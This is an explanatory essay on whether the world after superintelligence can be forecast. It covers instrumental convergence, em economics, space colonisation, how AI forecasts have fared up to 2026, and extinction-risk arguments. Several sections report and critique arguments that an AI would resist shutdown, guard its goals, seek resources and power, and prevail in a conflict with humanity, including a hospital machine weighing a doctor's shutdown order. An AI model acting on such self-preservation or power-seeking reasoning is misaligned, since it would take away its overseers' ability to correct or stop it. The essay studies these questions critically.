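*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an efficient system with almost any goal will try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, gather resources and avoid being destroyed or shut down. Nobody has to program these tendencies in, because they help the system achieve its goal. A machine trying to grow wheat, for example, has a reason to avoid being dismantled, because it could not grow wheat afterwards.

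Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He thought predicting behavior this way should work better as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to notice which means would help them.

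Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file their tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would interfere with almost everything else they want. He also warned against reading self-preservation literally, since a program that can copy itself need not preserve any one copy as long as something with the same goal carries on.

The forecast is that a superintelligence with a lasting goal will try to ensure that something continues to pursue that goal, and will gather more resources than it started with. Critics have argued that even if these actions would help achieve the goal, it doesn't follow that the superintelligence will take them.

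Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A third claim concerns how far an agent will go. Most people want a salary, few would harm others for a fortune, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Even if every superintelligence wanted some extra computing power, a forecaster would not know whether a given one would buy a few more chips or cover a continent with them.

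*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of sets of goals. A hospital machine may have the goals of helping its patients recover and obeying the doctors. When a doctor tells it to shut down, staying on would serve the first goal but go against the second, so nobody can predict what it will do from the first goal alone.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would take instructions as crudely as they often do in the examples. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the objection, but its answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act in a real one.

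Other critics question whether a superintelligence would have a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts the usual picture, in which one overriding goal determines everything else, with language models, whose answers to different prompts can seem to express inconsistent values. Such a system might gather resources during one task and give them up during the next. The convergence argument fits better if companies train systems to pursue one project for months, though even those systems may be less single-minded than the argument assumes.

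*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. If a man training for a marathon stops wanting to run it and then misses the race, he has not failed to pursue any goal he still has. A defender of the claim can reply that just before the change he still wanted to run, and could have foreseen that losing this goal would make him miss the race. Bostrom had already allowed exceptions to the claim. For example, an agent might deliberately adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal.

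"Power" may also be too vague to forecast. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but notes that a forecaster can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a shipyard gives more power than a radio station to an agent that wants to move cargo, but less to one that wants to change opinions. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the forecaster hardly needs to know the agent's goals if one option gives it the shipyard, the station and nearly everything else.

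### If many agents compete

Hanson thought that a forecaster could predict future motives from what today's creatures already want, since their descendants will probably want much of the same, and from selection, because some motives help whoever has them to multiply. Applying this to Clemmensen's list, he concluded that inheritance and selection both favour spreading into space and that neither favours a wish to die.

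Selection can make one group far more common than another without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two groups start at the same size and differ only in that one grows by 1% more in each generation. After ten generations it is about 10% larger than the other. After a thousand it outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to one, even if every member of the slower group remains content with its way of life. A forecaster who knew the growth rates but nothing about individual minds could still predict which group would be more common.

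Clemmensen objected that selection needs a population, and that only the first superintelligence would matter to people. It would also control its own motives, so it need not keep any it had inherited. Hanson replied that human cultures have chosen what to teach their young for thousands of years, yet selection has still strongly affected which cultures exist now. He also doubted that a vast mind could work without dividing itself into parts, which can vary and spread at different rates. Signal delays within such a mind give this reply some support. But a superintelligence might keep its parts from becoming independent competitors, as companies do with their departments.

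Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to forecast an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a program that copies the structure of a particular human brain closely enough to behave like the original person. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other forms of human-level AI, then uses ordinary economics to work out what would follow.

Hanson's central forecast concerns wages. If an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and the computer that runs her costs $1, whoever makes another copy of her gains $49 an hour. Owners, or the lawyer herself, therefore keep making copies until there are so many lawyers that the wage falls to little more than $1. Hanson expected the same in nearly every trade. Most ems would earn just enough to exist, while the economy doubled every month or so. Biological people could no longer compete for most work. Those who had owned shares or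 land could live on their investments and might become very rich, but those who had only their labour to sell would depend on charity.

Ems are human minds that mostly run faster, so the book describes weakly superhuman beings in Vinge's sense. Companies have so far built language models instead of emulations, but the argument about wages doesn't require emulated brains, only workers that are cheap to copy, owners who compete, and nobody to stop them. A government that taxed or rationed copies could keep wages higher, as could a single company with no rivals.

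According to Hanson (2008), how descendants behave on a frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate. Biologists can predict so much from selection because genes, animals and tribes coordinate only locally. If one authority controlled all the important machines, its preferences would matter more than economics.

### What the makers wanted

Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be many competing agents. His track hypothesis, that a forecaster could start from the makers' values, covers that case too. Under this hypothesis, each plausible value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events start along the track towards an attractor, they continue until they reach it.

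If the makers of a superintelligence wanted only pleasure, for example, the machine would gradually arrange matter into whatever produces the most pleasure. The result would be much harder to describe if they wanted people to live as they choose.

Nobody today can work out which physical structure would contain the most pleasure, so even a correct forecast might not tell people whether that structure would have arms or a face. The hypothesis also assumes that the most intelligent agents keep the goals they start with. Yudkowsky wrote in the same 1998 discussion that superintelligences would be better able to work out what is truly good and more likely to be influenced by it. If so, the makers' values would hardly matter. Bostrom denied that a being must "revolt" and choose a worthier goal once it is clever enough. In the 2012 paper he argued that more or less any level of intelligence could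 go with more or less any final goal, because by "intelligence" he means skill in prediction, planning and choosing means.

Bostrom acknowledged in 1998 that the makers might not get the values they intended, but attributed this to "a serious mistake". That now seems to understate the problem, because researchers can produce such failures in very simple systems. In one of Thorstad's examples, a program that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as systems train on broader experience. But a track hypothesis holds only if the values are nearly right and stay so under conditions that nobody could test beforehand.

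The builders may also disagree. A company's engineers, its shareholders and its government could each want a different attractor, and a compromise might not resemble any of the three. The 2012 paper therefore treats the builders' intentions as only one basis for prediction.

### Expansion into space

Bostrom's boldest forecast in 1998 was that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The forecast draws on several of these sources. Physics sets the maximum speed. Matter and energy are useful for many goals, so agents with otherwise different goals might all want distant stars. If agents compete for those stars, the faster ones will reach them first.

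In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models competition to colonize space. "Seeds" fly to a star or another useful place, grow a colony and send out more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty places, so whoever lands first keeps them. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the very front must eventually be those who travel as fast as they can while still replacing themselves.

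One surprising result is that, at the front, only one seed from each colony survives on average to found another, however many the colony launches. If two survived, some colonists could trade part of this growth for speed, pull ahead and become the new front. Making seeds tougher also helps enormously. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the journey, halving the danger per kilometre raises it to one in a million, because the new chance is the square root of the old one.

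Clemmensen thought the paper's assumptions were unsupported, since a superintelligence might conclude that all superintelligences would want to merge instead of expanding. Hanson answered that he assumed only that some parts expand, with some variety in how they do so. This makes his forecast stronger than it looks, because a single branch of descendants that wanted to expand would be enough, unless the others could stop it.

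Selection shapes the colonists more when there are more generations. Hanson's seeds make many hops, so small differences can add up. *Space races* considers long-range settlement, which needs few generations and limited resources, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. The expansion could still happen, but a forecaster would know less about which colonists would be in front and how much they would leave behind.

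Vinge had suggested the opposite, that the universe looks dead because civilisations past their own singularity are too strange for people to interact with. What astronomers observe is hard to square with Bostrom's view. A wave of colonisation moving at half the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If many civilisations had launched such waves, one should have reached us long ago. Yet astronomers have explained their observations without appealing to any such wave, and surveys that Hanson cites found no civilisation intercepting even 1% of the light from any star they examined.

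Strangeness explains the silence only if it applies to every civilisation and every part of each one. If even one group kept an interest in ordinary energy, its works might be visible. Rarity is a simpler explanation, because Bostrom's forecast concerns what happens after superintelligence arrives and could still be right if no civilisation nearby had ever reached that point. Vinge later remarked that self-destruction would explain the silence better than the singularity does. Alternatively, in Hanson's model, colonists hurry after the colonisation front and leave few people behind, so a region they crossed long ago might contain isolated untouched places like the Earth among large amounts of unused material. He still expected a wall of colonisation at some distance, and perhaps debris, so astronomers could find evidence for or against the model.

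Hanson's model also predicts when the expansion would start. While resources at home are doubling every year, a colony that waits ten years can launch about a thousand times as many seeds, and ten years is a short delay on a journey of centuries. He therefore expected colonists with the preferences that selection favours to stay in the solar system until economic growth begins to slow. If superintelligence caused a surge in growth, people looking for starships might see none until the surge was over.

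### How much each forecast assumes

The expansion forecast is a definite claim about thousands of stars, but someone who knew it was true would still not know whether people existed, or whether those on Earth had jobs. The table ranks the forecasts from the fewest assumptions to the most, though the order is a judgement and the middle rows could change places. None of the forecasts with few assumptions gives much information about ordinary human life.

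| Forecast | What has to be true | How much it assumes | What it tells people about ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages faster than light, and no fast exact method for problems proved intractable | Known physics and the proofs hold | Very little | Almost nothing |
| A superintelligence keeps its project going and gathers resources | It has lasting goals, and no other goal outweighs these means | A moderate amount | Something: it may want what people use, but nobody knows how much |
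| Expansion into space at a large fraction of the speed of light | Some agents want to expand, the engineering works and nobody stops them | A fair amount | Almost nothing |
| Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy | Copies can do most work cheaply, their owners compete and no authority limits copying | A lot | A great deal about work, income and property |
| The world settles into a state that its makers valued | The makers agree, the machine gets the values they intended and keeps them, and no rival interferes | The most | Potentially the most, once somebody knows which values won |

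## How forecasts of AI have fared so far

As technology advanced, Vinge's fellow science-fiction writers felt they could see less far into the future. If forecasters have the same problem, their predictions about AI should be getting worse as AI improves. By late 2026, enough deadlines had passed to check some of these predictions, including a few of Vinge's own.

### Vinge's dates and ranking

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "thirty years from now" can keep moving forever. In notes he added in 2003, he still thought the range was reasonable.

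Vinge's range could still prove correct, since nobody built a superintelligence before 2005 and the range extends to the end of 2030. By November 2026, AI systems were solving some mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve, but none far exceeded the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Vinge was less careful in the paper's abstract, where he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023. The forecast was wrong unless the methods of 2023 turn out to have been enough, which nobody can tell yet.

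Vinge deserves modest credit for the range, which is 25 years wide. He gave no probability, so "surprised" could mean that he saw a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong. I. J. Good had been bolder. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, Vinge also ranked what might happen, from most to least likely, while joking that it was "really foolish" to bet:

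1. A very hard takeoff in fine-grained distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small linked processors.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that people and machines are merging into one global organism.

In his 2003 notes, he used "hard takeoff" to mean a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff would take decades, or perhaps more than a century.

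His first choice has been wrong so far about the kind of machine, because the leading AI systems run in a small number of enormous data centres. The speed he predicted is still untested, since a takeoff of a few hundred hours could follow decades of slow improvement. His second choice looks much less likely than it did in 1998. The third has come partly true in a way he did not describe, because developers trained language models on text by millions of people, much of it on the internet. But stand-alone AI, which he considered the harder route, has advanced much further than direct links between brains and computers.

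### The signs he told people to watch for

Vinge distrusted single forecasts, including his own. In his lecture *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised programmers not to believe any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", but to work out several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

One predicted sign of an approaching singularity was that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until people saw lasting unemployment and not just a shift of jobs between industries. Machines are taking over higher levels of work, but lasting unemployment has not appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and finds no large effects on employment or economic output. There are hints of an effect on beginners. The Forecasting Research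 Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some members of the institute's panel blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

Another sign was that ideas would spread faster. In the original text of the 1993 paper, Vinge recalled that new ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture, and guessed that they now took about eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he aged. Nobody has a good measure of how fast ideas spread, and the little evidence available points the other way. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made forecasts for 2025 overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

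To judge whether a singularity was likely, Vinge relied most on how people build large systems. He wrote in 1998 that he would bet against a singularity if they kept using deterministic methods and calling the work "software engineering", but that one was likely if the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic methods closer to biology. In the 2005 talk he listed neural networks among these methods, described programming as "an exercise in training/teaching", and thought that hardware might now be fast enough for this approach.

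This was his best forecast, since developers train language models instead of writing out their rules. He even expected software so wasteful that the worst programmers of 2005 would look thrifty. But he chose this sign by intuition and gave no argument that systems built this way must become superhuman, so the fact that he was right about the method makes superhuman systems only somewhat more likely.

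### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge also described what failure would look like. He summed it up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which answers the rule that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

E = k × log₁₀ H

Under this law, every tenfold increase in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. If it held, Vinge expected large software projects to fail one after another, starting with the Y2K problem, the fear that older programs would misread the year 2000. Programs would grow bigger but do little more. Eventually hardware would level off too, and programmers would spend centuries maintaining old code.

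Y2K did little damage, and chips kept improving, but the formula may still be roughly right. The computing power that companies use to train AI has grown exponentially, while the best scores on Epoch's index have risen roughly in a straight line. This matches the formula, in which E rises by k every two years for as long as H grows tenfold every two years.

A law like this implies stagnation only if the next unit of effectiveness is worth no more than the last. Steady gains on Epoch's index have accompanied repeated doublings in the length of task that AI systems can finish. Vinge saw the problem himself and called his statement "a bungle" because he had never said what "effectiveness" measures.

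### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting world events. In November and December 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

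The miss looks smaller when counted in problems, because the set had only 15 and each was worth nearly seven percentage points. The expert's forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 had five. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

AI progress again appeared to outpace forecasts in spring 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey from 20 April to 11 May that asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours,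 close to both year-end forecasts.

The largest forecasting error may have been in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians could take several years to check it, so the forecasts have probably, but not certainly, failed.

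Todd compared many AI forecasts with what happened over the past eighteen months and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, especially superforecasters and the public. The heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. When they said something would happen in six months, a guess of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

### A scenario that ran too fast

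In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd reports a later range of 70–90%.

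The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine the grades. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, averaging over single predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The grade for the time horizon also depends on the baseline. It grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the curve they had published, which contained an error.

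The table lists some of these forecasts alongside others that Todd and the institute scored. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI can repair real software, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Median expert | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
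| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
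| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Public survey | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that participants in a public survey were about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated the leading companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

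Famous predictions have done worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five of them, four as misses. The correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the misses were predictions about work, namely that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are very few, and the site selects the loudest predictions, which are probably the most overconfident. Still, the results fit the other evidence that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI systems' scores on difficult tests, while bold claims about machines replacing people have come too early.

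Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. If he is right, forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores could still have had a fair idea of how useful the systems would be.

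### Why the dates for general AI are so far apart

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people across the board differ by more than twenty years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Start of an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | First general AI system | Early 2030s |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
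| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires it to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Covering every such occupation makes the standard much harder to meet. If there were 100 occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of passing in each by some date, its chance of passing in all of them would be only 37%. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

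Metaculus defines general AI differently, as a system that can pass a long conversational test against expert judges, do well on written exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. A machine could therefore meet the institute's definition but fail to meet Metaculus's because it lacked the dexterity to build the car. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi distinguishes two further milestones, a system that can fully automate AI research and one that can do every digital task.

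Definitions can't explain all the disagreement, because forecasts also differ when people are asked about the same measure. The median superforecaster expects METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Individuals are also unsure of their own forecasts. The experts' middle range for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

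Forecasters have also changed their dates. The median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system fell from around the middle of the century at the start of the 2020s to the early 2030s by 2023. During 2025 it moved a year or two later, although AI systems kept improving. Kokotajlo has changed his dates in both directions. His own estimate was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and in January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that he now expected the crucial steps around 2030, a little later than before. His group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as writing that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

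A forecaster can reasonably move a date later even while capabilities rise, if they rise more slowly than expected. But a move from around 2030 to 2027 in less than a year suggests that any single date deserves little weight. Zvi thought many of the November revisions were overdue, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving. He still put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

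In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers would have it. Her median fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds most of her assumptions correct and her conclusion about twenty years too late. But human-level AI has not arrived yet, so this judges her forecast against newer forecasts, not against the outcome. Forecasters, including Cotra, have changed their minds, but her original date could still turn out to be the better one if progress stalled.

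### Accuracy and distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist, spent the 1980s and 1990s collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts. He later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Skill can extend that limit. In a tournament he helped run in the 2010s, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, though most of the questions closed within a year.

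The number of years a forecast looks ahead is only a rough guide to how hard it is, because some things change slowly. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move.

The amount of change before a forecast's deadline probably matters more than the number of years. Faster progress would therefore reduce how many years ahead people can forecast, as it would in Popper's argument, even if they were as good at forecasting as before. That would give some support to Vinge's mild claim, but not enough to establish his strong claim that foresight fails at a particular point, however close forecasters are to it.

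Existing forecasts do not show whether foresight is shrinking. To find out, researchers would have to ask similar questions every year, looking the same distance ahead, and measure how early or late the forecasts were. Test scores are a bad measure of error because, as Todd remarks, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The institute's experts forecast progress on LiveCodeBench Pro about five years too late, and *AI 2027* forecast progress on SWE-bench Verified more than six months too early. Todd also reports that his own forecasts improved once he noticed, by the end of 2025, that the faster trend since 2024 was continuing. If there were a point that forecasters could not see past, those facing it should not be able to correct their errors so easily.

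### Before and after the threshold

Every AI forecast with a known result concerns the time before superintelligence. These results show how well people predict the approach to superintelligence, but they are very little evidence of how well people can predict what follows. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that is fed every day by the farmer who eventually kills it. If the chicken had forecast its breakfast each day, it would have been right every time until then. People can also be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive and still be right about its consequences, so missed dates do not show that those consequences are unknowable.

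The institute has asked one question that bears directly on Vinge's claim about scale. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026, experts gave on average an 11% chance that AI's impact will have reached level 10 by 2040, and a 24% chance of level 9. Superforecasters gave 8.5% and 23%. Both groups had raised their estimates over nine months, the superforecasters by more. Their past underestimates of AI test scores may not justify raising the 11%, because the question is about effects on society, and bold forecasts of those have so far come too early. Nobody can score the answers before 2040.

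### Forecasts by AI

AI might extend human foresight as well as shorten it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in Metaculus's quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20 points, though the 8.9-point lead could have been due to chance. By November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, both in the Metaculus Cup and on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised ones.

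These results cover fairly short-range forecasts. In March 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had reached their deadlines, mostly the ones due soonest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. Testing ten-year forecasts takes ten years. Researchers can get results sooner by asking a model about past events, but if the model was trained on text written after those events, the answer may have been in its training data.

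Conditional questions are a further difficulty, and nearly every useful question about superintelligence is conditional. One example is whether unemployment would pass 20% within two years if a company released a system that could do all office work. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions. Policymakers also need to know what the release would cause, which is even harder to forecast. Companies might release such a system during a boom, for example, and low unemployment afterwards would then be due more to the boom than to the system.

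Faster change also counteracts better forecasting. Suppose AI doubles how far ahead forecasts are reliable, from one year to two at today's pace of progress. If AI also doubles that pace, forecasts would again be reliable only one year ahead, although twice as much would happen in that year.

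## What unpredictability implies about catastrophic risk

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone can check forecasts of the world that follows it. People who think nobody can forecast past its arrival draw very different conclusions from that. Some conclude that it must be dangerous, others that good and bad outcomes are equally likely, that planning is pointless, or that everyone should go slowly.

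### Is the unknown dangerous?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge asked how bad the "Post-Human era" could be and answered, "Well ... pretty bad." He considered physical extinction one possibility, but not necessarily the most frightening. Drawing on how people treat animals, he imagined minds of human ability working as parts of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might seem human but have a dedication to one task that would have put them in a mental hospital in his day. He also described a good outcome, with near-immortality and kind treatment for anyone who chose to stay as they were. These examples show a wide range of possible outcomes, but not which are likely.

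In 1998 Vinge described a more specific danger, in which two states each believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The danger comes almost entirely from haste and rivalry, which people already understand, rather than from the strangeness of superhuman minds.

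Unpredictability alone doesn't make something dangerous. A reader can't predict the ending of an unfamiliar novel but is in no danger from it. Unpredictable change is dangerous if it is powerful and acts on something that works only within narrow limits. For example, people need air that is about one-fifth oxygen, so resetting the composition of the atmosphere at random would almost certainly kill them. A superintelligence might have that much power, but it would not act at random, so an argument that it is dangerous also needs a claim about its aims.

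Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such a claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the path to the outcome is unpredictable but the outcome is not. When an ice cube drops into hot water, nobody can say where each molecule will go, but anybody can say that the cube will melt. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose exactly what the systems end up wanting.
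2. Many different aims produce the same good behaviour during training, so the aims a system acquires will probably differ from the intended ones.
3. Very few possible aims are best served by a world full of healthy, free people. A machine with almost any other aim could use the matter and energy that people depend on.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humankind.
5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

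The ice cube example works in physics because vastly more arrangements of the molecules are melted than frozen, and physicists have good reasons to treat those arrangements as equally likely. Step 3 also counts possibilities, but with less justification, because training favours aims that fit human writing and human approval rather than picking at random from every possible aim. Whether the result is close enough to what people want depends on how training works and can't be determined by counting aims.

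Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that getting nearly everything right is not enough, because a good life depends on many things at once. If it depended on ten features and training had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right would be about 35%.

A superintelligence that got some human values wrong might still let people live. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving it alone, and Paul Christiano has argued that AI might well care about people at least that much. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give a stranger $77, about the same share of his fortune. But Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. People don't give something away just because they would hardly miss it,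 but they may if they care even a little about where it goes. The dispute is therefore about whether training would leave a superintelligence caring about people at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would lead to extinction is serious, but it relies on knowing something about training, aims and conflict. If nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, they would have no more reason to predict extinction than an optimist would have to predict a golden age.

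### Why ignorance does not mean even odds

Someone who distrusts both predictions might call the chances fifty-fifty. This applies the principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. The principle works for a die because its six faces are physically alike. The future has no natural division into equivalent outcomes, so the probabilities depend on how someone divides it up, as they did with Dan Clemmensen's list of seven motives for a superintelligence.

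Splitting probability equally between "good" and "bad" outcomes gives each one half. Splitting it equally among extinction, survival under the control of machines, little change and great improvement gives each one quarter. The chance of a bad outcome is still one half if only the first two count as bad, but three-quarters if little change does too. Extinction would get one half instead of one quarter if the categories were "people die out" and "people survive".

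Assigning equal probabilities also gives conflicting answers when the possibilities are measurements rather than categories. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides up to 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, only an eighth do. Similarly, someone who treats every duration of a takeoff as equally likely will disagree with someone who treats every speed as equally likely.

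*At a glance*, a guide to essays by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, lists one from July 2024 arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They pointed out that there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating the risk, so the estimates are only personal judgements expressed as numbers. This criticism applies equally to estimates of 1%, 50% and 99%. But a government that ignores all the estimates still has to allow a project or stop it, and the right choice depends on whether the risk is above or below some level.

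### Why plan for something nobody can foresee?

In the 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom pointed out that the unpredictability claim is a strong one, because it means both that people know little about the world after superintelligence and that they cannot find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events, because they could not predict the results of their actions. Few people who call the future unknowable accept this consequence. Vinge, for example, wanted people to look for safer routes.

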